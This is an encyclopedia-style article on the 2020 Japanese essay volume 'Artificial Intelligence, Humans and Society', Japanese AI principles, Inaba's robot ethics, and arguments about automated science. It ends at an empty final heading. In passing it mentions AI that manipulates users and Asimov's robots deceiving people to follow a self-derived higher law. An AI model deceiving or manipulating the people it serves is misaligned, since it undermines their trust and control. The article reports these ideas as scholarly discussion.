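# Shinichiro Inaba and the 2020 book "Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society" (人工知能と人間・社会)

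## The book, its editors and the debate it entered

*人工知能と人間・社会* ("Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society") is a Japanese collection of essays on how AI may change people's lives and the institutions they live under. Keiso Shobo in Tokyo published it in February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. The social philosopher Shinichiro Inaba edited it with Takehiro Ohya, Minao Kukita, Satoshi Narihara, Masaki Fukuda and Tomoaki Watanabe. The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, lists it at 373 pages and files it under AI and under science and society. Kyushu University, where Narihara teaches law, lists it at 392 pages, possibly because only one count includes front matter. In a note on the university's page for the book, Narihara writes that the contributors all ask how people and society will change as AI develops, and on what terms they should live alongside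 it.

The book has nine chapters in three parts, whose titles refer to the dream AI once had, the dreams it has now, and the reality that bears down on it.

| Part | Chapter |
|---|---|
| 1. The dream AI had, and the reality that followed | AI research, past and present |
| | Technological innovation and people: the acceptance of AI |
| | Designing architecture and law in the AI network society |
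| 2. The dreams AI has | AI and scientific research |
| | AI and sexual love: can AI and people build intimacy? |
| | AI and government |
| | AI and its moral capacity: on the conditions for legitimate government by AI |
| 3. The reality that assails AI | Profiling, reasons, personhood |
| | The governance of AI |

The library and Kyushu University list the same titles for the first three chapters, except that the library omits the second chapter's subtitle. The library credits the first chapter to Hiroshi Nakagawa and Shigeo Kawashima, the second to Watanabe and the third to Narihara. Kyushu University's list doesn't include authors' names, and the editors' names on the cover don't establish who wrote each of the other six chapters.

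In Narihara's title, "architecture" is a term from legal theory for the physical or software design of an environment, which steers behavior by making some acts possible and others impossible. "AI network society", also in the title, is the communications ministry's term for a society in which AI systems connect to one another and to people over networks.

### The editors

Inaba, born in 1963, is a professor in the Faculty of Sociology at Meiji Gakuin University. He took a first degree in social studies at Hitotsubashi University and did doctoral coursework in economics at the University of Tokyo, and he now works mainly in social philosophy. In 2016 he wrote an introduction to the ethics of space travel, with a chapter on robots. In 2019 he published a book on the philosophy of labour in the age of AI and an enlarged edition of his study of Hayao Miyazaki's manga *Nausicaä*.

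Ohya is a philosopher of law. Narihara and Fukuda work on information law, and Watanabe on information and communications policy. Kukita is an associate professor of informatics at Nagoya University and a philosopher of language and technology. His university profile, *KUKITA Minao*, also lists the philosophy of mathematics and robot ethics among his interests. He wrote about AI that evaluates people in *The Impact of Human-Evaluating AI on Interpersonal Relationships and Its Ethical Implications* (2019). The research-grant database KAKEN lists him as a co-investigator on a 2016–2020 project about human survival and the "singularity", the supposed moment when computers overtake people and become the driving force of technical progress.

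### The third AI boom

The editors were working during what Japanese authors call the third AI boom. The first began with the 1956 Dartmouth conference in the United States, which gave the field its name, as Takayuki Suzuki recounts in *はじめに* (2023), the preface to a later Keiso Shobo book on living with AI. The second came in the 1980s. Kukita wrote in *人工知能の倫理* (2017), a report on the ethics of AI for the communications ministry, that both booms gave way to a "winter" because results fell short of inflated expectations. He thought the third boom was different because people were already using the technology. His examples include Pepper, a robot that chats with shoppers, and IBM's Watson, which had searched a mass of medical papers and alerted doctors that a patient might have leukaemia.

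Newspapers took up the subject faster than scholars did. In *本書の問題意識と概要* (2019), the economist Isamu Yamamoto reported searching the morning edition of the *Nikkei*, Japan's main business daily, for the word "AI" in Japanese. He found 107 articles in 2014, 1,096 in 2016 and 2,199 in 2018. A Google Scholar search for work on AI's economic effects returned 337, 528 and 727 items for the same years. Keyword counts are crude, but the difference is large, with newspaper articles increasing about twentyfold and scholarly items about twofold. Yamamoto suggested that research lagged partly because AI had not yet spread far enough to give economists much to measure.

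Much of the early attention went to the fear that machines would escape control. In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had set up an ethics committee, whose members included engineers, a science fiction novelist and a science writer. In *人工知能と倫理*, committee members Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016) reported that nearly all the experts in their discussions doubted that AI posed such a risk by itself, because nobody then knew a workable way to build a machine that could rewrite itself into a better one. They attributed much of the public's fear to Hollywood. But they did not dismiss the risk, noting that experts had misjudged technologies before, and they found credible a Google team's analysis of how a badly chosen objective could lead an AI system to do unintended harm.

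The committee worried more about how people would use AI. A program that converses well could manipulate someone into buying things, doing wrong or falling in love. The committee's draft code of June 2016 was therefore addressed to researchers and developers, with ten articles covering matters such as fairness, privacy and honest conduct. The final version, in early 2017, had nine articles, the last of which calls for AI itself to follow ethical rules.

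### From Asimov's laws to human-centred AI

The communications ministry had begun similar work earlier. In *AI原則の体系化と今後のガバナンスの方向*, a Hitotsubashi University working paper on AI principles and governance, Ichikawa (2020) believes the ministry was the first government body anywhere to call for principles on AI. In January 2015 the ministry's research institute announced a study group, citing the prediction that computers would surpass human ability in 2045. That June the group recommended drawing up principles, with Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics as a reference. A successor council on "AI networking" met from February to June 2016, and the ministry presented eight draft principles to the G7 countries in April. In October 2016 the ministry reorganised the council into the council on the AI network society.

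Shoko Suzuki's *AI 時代の技術文明と人間社会*, published in the ministry's journal, describes AI networking as the process by which AI enters everyday devices and those devices link up and work together. Hori's *人工知能として認識されない人工知能の埋め込まれる社会に向けて* identifies a difficulty for anyone writing guidelines, which helps explain the stress on networks. Even if each system is sound and its developers have kept every rule, the systems may interact in ways nobody foresaw. Hori, an engineer who also sat on the AI society's ethics committee, concluded that society needed to consider new forms of responsibility and rights as well as better machines.

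In July 2017 the council published draft guidelines "for international discussion", which set out nine principles for AI developers. The ministry had used the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines as one model. Many countries later built those guidelines into their privacy laws, so Ichikawa infers that officials expected AI principles to become law eventually. Industry objected strongly, and the ministry presented the draft as non-regulatory and non-binding. In August 2019 the ministry issued ten further principles for the people and firms that use AI.

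In parallel, the Cabinet Office convened a panel on AI and human society in May 2016 and a second council in May 2018. In March 2019 the government adopted seven principles for a human-centred AI society. The business magazine *Works*, in *人事のAI原則* (2019), explained them to personnel managers as a model of how companies and individuals should behave in a society centred on people instead of machines. The OECD, which the communications ministry had lobbied, agreed its own AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 followed in June.

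Ichikawa is unimpressed by much of this work, foreign and Japanese. The lists contain fairly obvious items (human rights, fairness, transparency, security, accountability) without specifying which feature of AI calls for each item or what institutions should follow from it. As of October 2020, he also saw no particular move in Japan to turn the principles into regulation, although some legal scholars wanted one. The 2020 volume therefore came out when Japan had many principles but little agreement on what to do with them.

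### Kukita's report to the ministry's council

Kukita's report is the clearest documented link between the editors and this policy work. He submitted it to the council on the AI network society on 6 November 2017. Two and a half weeks earlier, Nishida had given the same council a talk, *選択肢としての人工知能* (2017), on the history of AI and the choices it gives society. So the council was hearing from several academics, and Kukita's involvement is not evidence that the 2020 book began there.

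Most of the report is a survey of organisations, which Kukita sorted by region and then by type: governments, non-profit groups, companies and universities. The American entries include two White House reports of 2016, the Future of Life Institute with its 23 Asilomar principles, and the ethics unit that DeepMind had opened a month earlier (he listed the London laboratory under its American owner, Google). For Europe he listed, among others, the RoboLaw project on the legal implications of robotics and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Japan's entries were the ministry's council itself, the Cabinet Office's panel and a few scholarly groups. He concluded that Japan lagged, with the state leading most of its discussion of safety and universities and non-profits doing little on a large scale.

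He also suggested that Americans and Europeans took the danger of AI more seriously, citing books in which Nick Bostrom and James Barrat warn about it. Two books are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and his own survey includes a Stanford panel that thought AI unlikely to threaten humanity in the near future.

The reading guide that follows covers twenty-three books on robots, drones, work, privacy and superintelligence. It includes Inaba's introduction to space ethics, so Kukita was presenting a future co-editor's ideas on robots to the council more than two years before the 2020 volume appeared.

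Kukita turned to his own view of what is ethically wrong, or might go wrong, with AI only in the last few pages. Ethics, as he used the word, deals with values such as dignity, fairness and autonomy, which go beyond the prosperity and efficiency that economists and engineers measure. Any technology can endanger these values, so to find what is peculiar to AI, he started from the American author Jerry Kaplan's definition of it as the continual advance of automation and asked what machines were now automating for the first time.

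His first answer was personal choice. Older machines follow fixed rules and give everyone the same result, whereas networked AI collects data on each person's behavior and uses it to tailor suggestions. All such systems are biased, by design or by accident. Discriminatory bias is plainly bad, but Kukita argued that even innocuous bias threatens autonomy, because something external then steers what is most a person's own. He quoted Goethe's Werther, who says that anyone can have his knowledge but that his heart belongs to him alone.

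The reading guide contains a possible reply to Kukita. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that nobody can deliberate over every choice, so institutions should set good defaults and let people depart from them. This argument answers Kukita when people can see the default and refuse it, but it is weaker when a system gradually changes what they want.

Kukita's argument about responsibility builds on the one about choice. Following the social psychologist Toshiaki Kozakai, he held that the modern idea of responsibility depends on the idea of an autonomous individual. If machines increasingly shape people's decisions, including moral ones, it becomes unjust to blame them as heavily as before. Engineers who want to build moral values into devices, or moral reasoning into AI, therefore cannot leave existing practices of blame unchanged. Kukita did not say who should take on the responsibility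 that individuals would no longer bear.

He also pointed to emotional labour, work such as nursing, teaching and serving customers in which people have to manage their own feelings. Machines were moving into these jobs, and he expected them to move on to unpaid emotional labour among friends, lovers and relatives, with large effects on human relationships.

The report closes with two opinions that Kukita considered mistaken. One is that technology has always caused trouble but benefits humanity in the long run, so it would be wrong to give up AI's future gains over some risk. Kukita asked whether the convenience people enjoy today compensates those who suffered from industrial pollution diseases. He argued that people have a duty to leave future generations a life no worse than the present one, but not to suffer for those generations' comfort. This argument works well when one group is harmed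 for another's gain, but less well when the same people could both gain and lose, as patients might from a diagnostic system.

The other opinion is that technology is neutral, as in the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. Kukita answered that science favours what is general, repeatable and measurable, that engineering also favours efficiency and control, and that promoting both sidelines whatever is unique or hard to measure. Some products are also prone to misuse. A narcotic can be used as a medicine, but people are far more likely to abuse it.

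### The two opening chapters

The 2020 volume starts with history. Nakagawa and Kawashima divide their chapter into the course of AI research, the ideas behind AI, and changes in how society has viewed and dreamed about it. Nishida's talk to the ministry's council gives an idea of what such a history has to cover. His timeline goes from Alan Turing's abstract computing machine of 1936 to the conversation program ELIZA in 1966, the critical Lighthill report in 1973, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, and the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997.

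A month after the volume appeared, Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, published a comparison of AI ethics guidelines, *AI倫理指針の動向とパーソナルAIエージェント* (2020). He attributes the wave of guidelines from about 2016 partly to talk of the singularity, which made people want to bind AI to ethical rules. In a passage that Ichikawa quotes, Nakagawa adds that this fear faded as researchers came to think human-level AI was a long way off, and that more immediate problems took its place. Ichikawa's chronology supports this account for official documents. The ministry's 2015 announcement referred to the singularity, while the European Commission's 2019 guidelines named concerns such as the tracking of individuals and the scoring of citizens.

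In *Distinction and Intersection of Mental Dimension / Social Dimension*, Kawashima approaches AI ethics through neo-cybernetics, a body of theory about systems that produce and maintain themselves. He separates the mental dimension from the social one and argues that AI has not yet entered the mental system. Toru Nishigaki had drawn a stronger conclusion from related ideas in a 2016 paperback that Kukita summarised for the council. Nishigaki argued that machines cannot grasp meanings or have purposes because they only carry out human instructions, whereas living things make themselves.

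Watanabe's chapter concerns technological innovation and people, and its subtitle narrows the topic to the acceptance of AI. A cultural explanation for that acceptance circulated in Japan. Ichikawa cites interviews in which the AI researcher Junichi Tsujii says that foreigners tend to picture robots as monsters, while the Japanese picture them as protectors or friends because Japan has no tradition of a creator god who set humans apart. A few remarks by AI researchers cannot establish how a nation feels about intelligent machines, and Matsuo and colleagues say that the public commonly finds AI frightening. They also mention a memorial service in Japan for 71 of Sony's AIBO robot dogs, which were about to be taken apart for reuse.

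## Inaba on human-like machines and work

Inaba is the first-listed editor of the 2020 volume, but neither the National Diet Library's record nor Kyushu University's list shows whether he also wrote one of the last six chapters, a preface or an afterword. His views on human-like machines appear in two earlier texts. *宇宙倫理学の試み* (2015), "An Attempt at Space Ethics", is a lecture for a science and engineering course at Kochi University of Technology. The longer *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点*, a paper on where the ethics of space, robots and human enhancement meet, grew out of talks he gave to a Kyoto bioethics group in 2013.

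### Human-level autonomy and human likeness

Inaba began the Kochi lecture with robots, although its subject was space. He limited the discussion to human-level autonomous robots, meaning hypothetical machines that set and pursue their own ends as flexibly as a person. In 2015 he thought nobody knew whether such machines were possible in principle, though nobody had shown them to be impossible. Even if they were possible, engineers might be unable to build them, or might find them not worth building. If they were worth building, people would still have to decide whether they should build them.

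Inaba said that many roboticists, especially those who work on practical machines, had already decided against making robots human-like. He cited Shigeo Hirose, who wrote an introduction to robot design for young readers. On this view, people are the most efficient way to do what people can do, so robots are useful for doing other things, which require a different shape.

Inaba doubted that it would work as a compromise to give a robot a human-level mind and a body that suits its job. He argued that to reach human-level intelligence, a robot needs at least a society of other robots and people who deal with it. A machine too unlike people to take part would either fail to develop such a mind or develop one and live as a "monster". He therefore thought it sensible to keep practical robots mindless, or at most as clever as the higher animals, which would make human-level robots a luxury.

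The claim that minds develop in company is more convincing than the claim that a mind needs a human shape to have company. Inaba's paper discusses at length fictional people who exist only as software. He explains that they inherited a simulated world made for minds that once had bodies. This suggests that a robot needs a shared way of life and a means of communicating, but perhaps not a human body.

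He found another way round the problem in *PLUTO*, Naoki Urasawa's manga based on an Osamu Tezuka story. Its giant fighting robots each have a second, human-looking body for daily life, so they can do work that no person could do and still live among people. But a remote-controlled machine or a surgically altered human might do the same work, which leaves the question of why a human-level robot is needed. Inaba concluded that one would be needed only where, as in deep space, the distance is too great for remote control, the pace is too fast for human nerves and the job calls for judgment on the spot.

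### Science fiction as a method

Inaba argued from a comic because of a limit in how scientists often model systems. They list the quantities that matter, write equations for how these change, and calculate the system's path from a given starting point. But in living things and societies, he pointed out, a new factor may appear along the way, or one that everybody had rightly ignored may become important. The system then has more variables than the original equations include.

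A modeller could add a hidden variable that controls how many other variables there are, but would have to know beforehand what was going to appear. Inaba called this a rigged game, played from the standpoint of God, which works only for events that have already happened. He thought forecasters should give up calculating the path and try to get a rough idea of the "space of possibilities" through which it might run.

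Fiction helps because most people want to know what a particular future would be like, and a novelist can describe one vividly. Inaba thought reading a story as a forecast was basically fruitless. Good stories give readers a feel for the surrounding possibilities, which scientific inquiry can then examine better than fiction can. In his own work he took situations from novels and comics and tested them against physics, economics and ethics.

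The weak point of starting from science fiction is the choice of situations, because the genre follows fashion. Inaba says that writers up to the middle of the twentieth century liked mutants with psychic powers, while those of the 1980s turned to engineered bodies, software minds and virtual worlds. A philosopher who starts from novels could easily miss a future that no novelist finds exciting.

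### From space settlement to robots

Space settlement was a traditional theme of the genre, and Inaba was sceptical about it. Gerard O'Neill had proposed large artificial colonies in the 1970s on the assumption that the population would outgrow the Earth. Inaba answered that population growth was slowing sharply and would probably level off within the next two centuries. He also did not expect wealth from space to set off a new population boom, because modern societies mostly use higher productivity to improve living standards and education, not to have more children. Settlement would then depend on how many people wanted to leave.

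He thought such people would do best inside a hollowed-out asteroid, which provides ore to sell and rock to block radiation, though the mine might last only decades, or a few centuries at most. Colonists within the Moon's orbit could still talk with people on Earth and share their culture, because signals take only seconds. Colonists much farther out would live apart from Earth, and over hundreds or thousands of years their descendants might alter their bodies to suit their surroundings. At the extreme, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined humans engineered to survive in a vacuum. Inaba tentatively advised that if humanity wants to stay roughly as it is, it should go to space for research and resources and not to live there.

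Travel to other stars makes the choice starker. At a few per cent of the speed of light, a ship needs centuries to reach even stars about ten light years away. Ordinary humans could make the journey only as a self-contained society, over several generations, with no way to turn back or call for help. Sending a robot is far easier, but its questions would take years to reach Earth, so on arrival it would have to make its own decisions. The hardest case would be meeting intelligent beings, and astronomers could not warn the robot about a civilization that had not yet discovered radio.

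This is Inaba's best practical case for a human-level robot, and he conceded that it is narrow. Ordinary probes are enough for studying stars and planets, and he thought contact unlikely. At Kochi he added that sending a probe to look for intelligent life would make sense only after observers on Earth had found a strong candidate.

### What makers would owe

Even this case raises an ethical problem. A robot with human-level autonomy would have personhood, meaning that it could hold rights and duties and be held responsible for its acts. Nobody could simply order it onto a one-way mission. Inaba told the Kochi students that human adventurers can volunteer for such a trip and take responsibility for the choice, but that a robot designed for the mission never had a choice about how to live. People would therefore have to be more careful with the robot than with the human. He acknowledged the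 paradox and attributed it to the robot's childlike dependence on its makers.

Inaba wrote that if people cannot help treating a machine as human, they may regard it as roughly as intelligent and free as a human. He did not try to define what makes a machine a person. His view is close to what Jiro Inonohara calls the relational approach in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* (2022), a survey of the debate on robots' moral status. Philosophers who take that approach avoid the unpromising search for facts about a robot's consciousness. The drawback is that people become attached to machines very easily, as the memorial service for AIBO robot dogs shows. Inaba accepted the risk of error because, for his purposes, a robot that behaves exactly as if it had a mind counts as having one.

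The makers' duties follow from the robots' personhood. The first few prototypes would be fairly easy to look after, because their developers would raise them with care and society would share the cost. Mass production is harder, because anyone who buys a person is a slave owner, and so is a manufacturer who claims to own one. A manufacturer could free each robot on completion, but then could not recover the cost of making it.

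Inaba's solution was to treat the robot as a child. Parents may encourage a child to take over the family business or support them in old age, but may not force it to. Likewise, a robot's makers could control it for a limited time, provided they eventually freed it. Once they had recovered their investment, they would have to free the robot if it wanted freedom and could handle it, and any further work would require an ordinary employment contract. Inaba compared the arrangement to indentured service. The makers' liability would also be limited, as a parent's is, because the robot would learn and act on its own judgment. Built-in rules would not change this. In Isaac Asimov's stories, for example, the robots work out for themselves a higher law, to protect humanity as a whole, and deceive people to follow it.

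The analogy with children is weakest when it comes to money. Parents do not keep their children until they have recouped the cost of raising them. A manufacturer that sets both a robot's debt and its rate of repayment could postpone the robot's freedom indefinitely. Inaba expected abuses worse than those of historical slavery, and thought the system would be stable only if robots demanded their rights. A manufacturer might also give a robot a longing for deep space, so that it sincerely volunteered to go there. Parents influence what their children want too, but the analogy sets no limit on how far a manufacturer may go in shaping a robot's desires.

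He doubted that anyone would make such robots in large numbers, since people who want a child can have or adopt one. He expected most autonomous robots to be like sheepdogs, able to work alone but not to bear responsibility. In law they would fall somewhere between persons and things, and he suspected that deciding how to treat them would be a harder ethical problem than deciding how to treat robots who were plainly persons. Rights and duties would be little help with them, so he looked to ideas of care and training.

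### Robots that earn a living

Before his 2019 book on labour, *AI時代の労働の哲学*, Inaba sketched an economics of robot work in an appendix to the paper from his Kyoto talks. The appendix starts from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which the rich have their minds copied into software before they die. The copies live off investments and must pay for computing time. When computing becomes expensive, the poorer ones slow down or stop.

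Inaba argued that the copies don't get jobs because they are too slow, since even the richest run at less than a tenth of human speed. If they could keep up, they could process information for living people, operate robots in dangerous places or play characters in virtual theme parks. People would build and maintain the computers in return, so each side would depend on the other, and the copies would no longer have to live on money they already had.

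The argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can write ten reports or make five repairs, and a person can write one report or make one repair. The robot gives up two reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes a repair in exchange for one and a half reports, both gain.

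Inaba saw that robots and software people might eventually outnumber and outperform humans. He wrote that comparative advantage would still hold, but ended the paper by asking what humans' advantage would be. In the example, the person's pay is also capped at two reports an hour, because above that price the robot would do its own repairs. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but not that a person's earnings will cover food and rent, especially if robots are bidding for the same land and energy. Unlike Egan's copies, people can't slow down when they run short of money.

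### Ohba's review

Inaba developed these ideas in his 2016 introduction to space ethics. Hirotsugu Ohba (2018) reviewed the book in the journal *社会と倫理* ("Society and Ethics") and praised Inaba for extending applied ethics into the far future and for linking space with AI. But Ohba found the book too narrow for an introduction. He wrote that it is really about the ethics of space settlement and should have covered some more familiar topics.

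Inaba judges what is permissible from the standpoint of liberalism, the political outlook centred on individual freedom and rights. Ohba's main criticism was that other forces, such as nationalism, also shape liberal states, and that these forces have driven space development while liberalism has tended to restrain it. A study of what liberals could accept may therefore fail to predict what governments will do. Inaba had partly anticipated this in the paper, where he said that he was assuming a liberal order and warned that forced labour could return at remote outposts. That does not fully answer Ohba, who wanted nationalism examined alongside liberalism.

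He also pointed out that liberalism limits governments but encourages private ventures. Companies that reach space first could turn their practices into rules that disadvantage latecomers or endanger people on Earth. The objection is serious because Inaba did allow for private settlers, but mostly as communities that want to be left alone.

Finally, Ohba suggested that liberalism may not remain valid forever. On a spacecraft, one person who makes a hole in the hull can kill everyone, so freedom there may have to be different from freedom on Earth. Ships and aircraft already restrict their passengers without denying that they have rights, so this example isn't enough to support his claim. His other example is more troubling for Inaba. If AI surpasses humans and takes the leading role in space, ethical ideas that evolved on Earth, including the duty to free a human-level robot, may not suit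 it.

### Deguchi's alternative: AI as a fellow

Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, starts from AI that already exists. In *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The Proper Relationship between People and AI"), a presentation on the communications ministry's website that cites his papers from 2025, he describes AI as overtaking people intellectually and entering every field of inquiry. As well as lost jobs, he worries that people who think of themselves as the most intelligent beings on Earth may lose their self-esteem and sense of being needed, a condition he calls "human unemployment".

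Deguchi blames a belief, which he traces to Aristotle, that human worth depends on what people can do. He would base it instead on the fact that nobody can act alone. A cyclist, for example, needs the bicycle, its makers, roads, oxygen and gravity. Deguchi adds that the subject of an act must include everything sufficient for it as well as everything necessary, and that only one participant must be able to know it is taking part. He concludes that a "we" rides the bicycle, with the cyclist as one member. He applies the same reasoning to thinking and deciding, which also depend on bodies, language and other people. In his view, each person is irreplaceable to the "we" in which they act, however intelligent AI becomes.

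Deguchi's argument depends heavily on the premise about sufficiency, which is open to challenge because people ordinarily distinguish between whoever does something and the conditions that make it possible. Even if he is right, his conclusion offers little to someone who has lost their job. For example, a translator whose clients now use a machine gains little from being indispensable to her own bicycle rides.

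From this account of action, Deguchi derives the fellowship model, in which every member of a "we" has some moral claims, though members who can act morally have more. He places today's AI in the outermost ring, with stones and tools, because it lacks consciousness, pain and moral agency. It still has a right not to be thrown away without a special reason, such as being harmful or broken beyond repair. Its owner becomes a temporary keeper with a duty to reuse or recycle it. If AI someday became a moral agent, it would join people in the innermost ring. No member may occupy the centre and make the others serve its interests one-sidedly, so Deguchi rejects treating AI as either humanity's slave or its master. Kyoto University presents his book on the subject as an answer to how people can become "best friends" with AI.

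His model also allows people to punish a harmful AI system. Because AI has a right against disposal, they can punish it by suspending that right and then switching it off or scrapping it, without having to make it capable of suffering. Deguchi accepts joint decisions by people and AI as long as people keep the final say, which they would lose if AI brainwashed them or made them dependent.

Inaba holds that a being that cannot answer for its acts has no rights in the strict sense, although people should not mistreat an animal-like robot. A mindless machine may be used simply as a tool. Deguchi objects to one-sided service even from a mindless machine, but it is hard to see what a two-way relationship with something that has no interests would involve, and in practice his rule mostly restrains wasteful owners. His objection is stronger against Inaba's indentured robots, which would be persons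 required to work off the cost of their own manufacture.

Inaba mostly considered robots that are either persons or something like sheepdogs. The AI that Deguchi describes fits neither description, because it outperforms people intellectually without being a moral agent.

Inaba ends his paper by asking what humans would still be good for, and Deguchi also offers an answer to this question. Scientists who measured the speed of light by different methods got different results, because every method has its own hidden errors. They learned to combine many methods so that the errors partly cancelled out. Deguchi argues that people and AI also have different biases, so they should investigate independently, compare their results and settle somewhere in between. People would remain necessary as long as they thought differently from AI, even if they thought less well.

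This works only if the errors differ, and Deguchi accepts that an AI too much like humans would share their biases. The size of the errors also matters. Suppose a person and an AI system make independent estimates whose errors average zero. A simple average of the two is better than the AI's estimate alone only if the person's mean squared error is less than three times the AI's. A weighted average can still benefit from a less accurate person, but the benefit shrinks as the gap in accuracy widens and could become too small for anyone to pay for.

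## What AI may do to scientific research and to intimacy

Deguchi would keep people in research because they make different errors from AI. Makoto Kureha and Minao Kukita, who wrote the 2020 volume's chapter "AI and scientific research", ask what people get out of science besides correct results. Another chapter, "AI and sexual love", asks in its subtitle whether AI and people can build intimacy. People value both discovery and love for their own sake, so they could lose something even if machines did both well.

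### The alienation of science

Kureha, a philosopher now at Yamaguchi University, was working in a robotics laboratory at Osaka University when the book came out. A year later he presented the chapter's main idea at a Japan Science and Technology Agency workshop. His slides, *科学哲学から見た科学の自動化* (2021), define the alienation of science as science losing its original aims, such as understanding, or its values, such as creativity. For example, he said, science might become something that humans cannot understand or that no longer aims at understanding, or it might leave people no room to be creative. Either could happen even if science kept producing accurate predictions.

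A separate idea is "alien science", which understands the world differently from human science. Biologists struggle to tell which features of life are essential because all the organisms they know belong to one lineage. Philosophers have a similar problem, since they have had only one science to study. A second science, developed by machines, would give philosophers a comparison. But if people could not follow it, it would alienate them from science.

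The philosopher Ryo Uehara summarises the chapter's reasoning in *人工知能・科学・人間のトリロジーの将来* (2022). Human scientists prize simple theories, but Kureha and Kukita argued that AI-based science may not need simplicity. Newton explained a falling apple and the Moon's orbit with one law, which suits a human mind. A neural network can predict well with millions of parameters, which anyone can inspect but which are too numerous for a person to interpret. Most people who use a spectrometer don't fully know how it works, but some expert does, whereas even experts may not know why a deep learning prediction succeeds. Kureha and Kukita compared such science to an oracle that is often right, and expected people to feel uneasy about using its results.

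Uehara uses Ptolemy's astronomy to show why accurate predictions are not enough. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had the planets move on small circles carried around larger ones. The small circles don't exist, but his system predicted the planets' positions about as well as the early Sun-centred models did. Astronomers could find the mistake because they could read the theory. A neural network might contain something equally fictitious without anyone being able to tell.

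Kureha was less sure that opacity is a problem that must be solved. He points out in his slides that standards of intelligibility change, as they did for the idea that bodies can act on each other at a distance. Human thinking is partly opaque too, though he thought there was a difference of degree.

### Kureha on artificial creativity

Whether machines would push human creativity out of science depends partly on whether machines can be creative. Kureha (2023) takes up that question in *Implications of Automating Science*, a modified English translation of his part of the chapter. He starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to humanity, but a scientific discovery has to be new to humanity.

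An old objection to the idea of machine creativity, going back to Ada Lovelace's comments on Charles Babbage's analytical engine, is that a machine does only what its programmer tells it to do, so any creativity belongs to the programmer. Alan Turing replied that people's original work may also grow from what others taught them. Kureha takes this reply seriously but thinks critics can repair the objection by arguing that creativity may require autonomy in the philosophical sense, the freedom to set one's own goals. A machine can work without supervision and still lack that freedom.

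He saw little prospect of autonomous AI scientists in the near future, so he found it reasonable, for the time being, to say that machines only simulate creativity. But a simulation might perform as well as real creativity, and researchers who want to automate science may want only a useful tool. He therefore set autonomy aside and asked how a machine could make discoveries of the same quality. He drew three possible methods from Boden's three types of creativity.

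One method is to combine familiar ideas. Darwin combined Malthus's account of overpopulation with what he knew about selective breeding and how species diverge. A machine can combine ideas endlessly, but most combinations are worthless. A combination is more surprising when its ideas are far apart, but its value depends on how relevant they are to each other, and few combinations are both surprising and valuable. People may find the good ones by analogy. But the psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed several working laboratories and found that scientists rarely drew analogies from distant fields and used analogies more to explain than to form hypotheses.

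A machine could instead explore what Boden calls a conceptual space, which for a scientific question is the set of all possible hypotheses. Charles Goodyear spent years mixing rubber with whatever substances he had before he found that sulphur made it resist heat and cold. Kureha follows the philosopher David Novitz in regarding this as an important discovery but not a creative one like Newton's or Darwin's. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that in a large enough space, an effective search is indistinguishable from true creativity. Kureha disagrees, because a search that follows existing rules finds only what those rules allow.

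The most radical discoveries change the space itself. Kepler gave up the assumption that planets move in circles, and mathematicians created new geometries by dropping Euclid's parallel postulate. If researchers could list a problem's constraints, a machine could try removing or altering each one, but in most scientific problems nobody can state them precisely. This hampers human scientists too, and Kureha suggests that it may be why discoveries depend so much on luck.

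He concludes that nothing in principle rules out creative discovery by AI, but that nobody yet knew enough about human creativity to automate it. He also worries about the use of exhaustive search as a shortcut. Hiroaki Kitano, the director of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, wants AI systems to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, with the goal of making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Supporters could call this a non-human kind of creativity. Kureha answers that if an exhaustive search isn't creative when a person does it, it isn't creative when a machine does.

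That answer assumes that the process matters as well as the result, which Kureha had left open in his slides. If only the result matters, a hypothesis that is new, surprising and valuable is creative however the machine arrived at it.

He expected trouble for researchers even if machines never became creative. Governments pay for science largely because it is useful. If automated research produced more useful results, they might move their money to it, and the creative work that only humans could do would shrink. Ross King, whose robot Adam formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, had predicted that automation would free scientists for creative leaps. Kureha doubted this because earlier automation had created dull jobs, such as maintenance.

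Kureha found a precedent in the physicist Alvin Weinberg's 1961 complaint that scientists with large budgets were spending money instead of thinking. Weinberg wanted big science to flourish without trampling little science, and Kureha wants AI-driven science to flourish without doing the same to humanity's science. Policymakers would have to divide funds between the two, protect researchers' jobs and reconsider what universities teach.

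### What explanations are worth

Kukita gives a practical reason for wanting science that people can understand. In a 2021 talk, *What are explanations worth in science?*, he asks why scientists prefer simple and general theories. Accuracy is obviously valuable, since it is better to know where a bomb will land to within a metre than to within a kilometre. He argues that simplicity and generality are useful because they help ideas spread. When someone explains one set of observations with a short formula, others can apply it to new cases.

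Kukita describes how ideas move at three levels. For movement within a single mind, he draws on the archaeologist Steven Mithen's theory that modern humans, unlike Neanderthals, could carry an idea from one area of life to another. Within a group, people learn skills that none of them could have invented alone, such as the long process that removes the poison from cassava. Between groups, Jared Diamond attributes Eurasia's early technical lead to its east–west shape, which let crops, and with them products and ideas, spread within one climate zone. Mithen's and Diamond's theories are speculative, but Kukita doesn't need them to show that a short formula is easier to pass on than a network with millions of parameters. Anyone can copy a trained network too, but people cannot easily take one idea out of it and use that idea elsewhere.

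Kukita also thinks that understanding is a pleasure, and that AI may give people fewer chances to enjoy it. He quotes the writer George Szpiro, who said he gained no deeper insight from the computer proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. But mathematicians have changed their standards before. Some objected to non-constructive proofs, which show that something exists without producing an example, but later accepted them because they were so productive. Kukita expects AI science to spread for the same reason. He compares the change to what the industrial revolution did to the meaning of work, and suggests that people may also lose some of their awe of nature and their sense of responsibility for it.

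### Uehara's reply and a test from 2026

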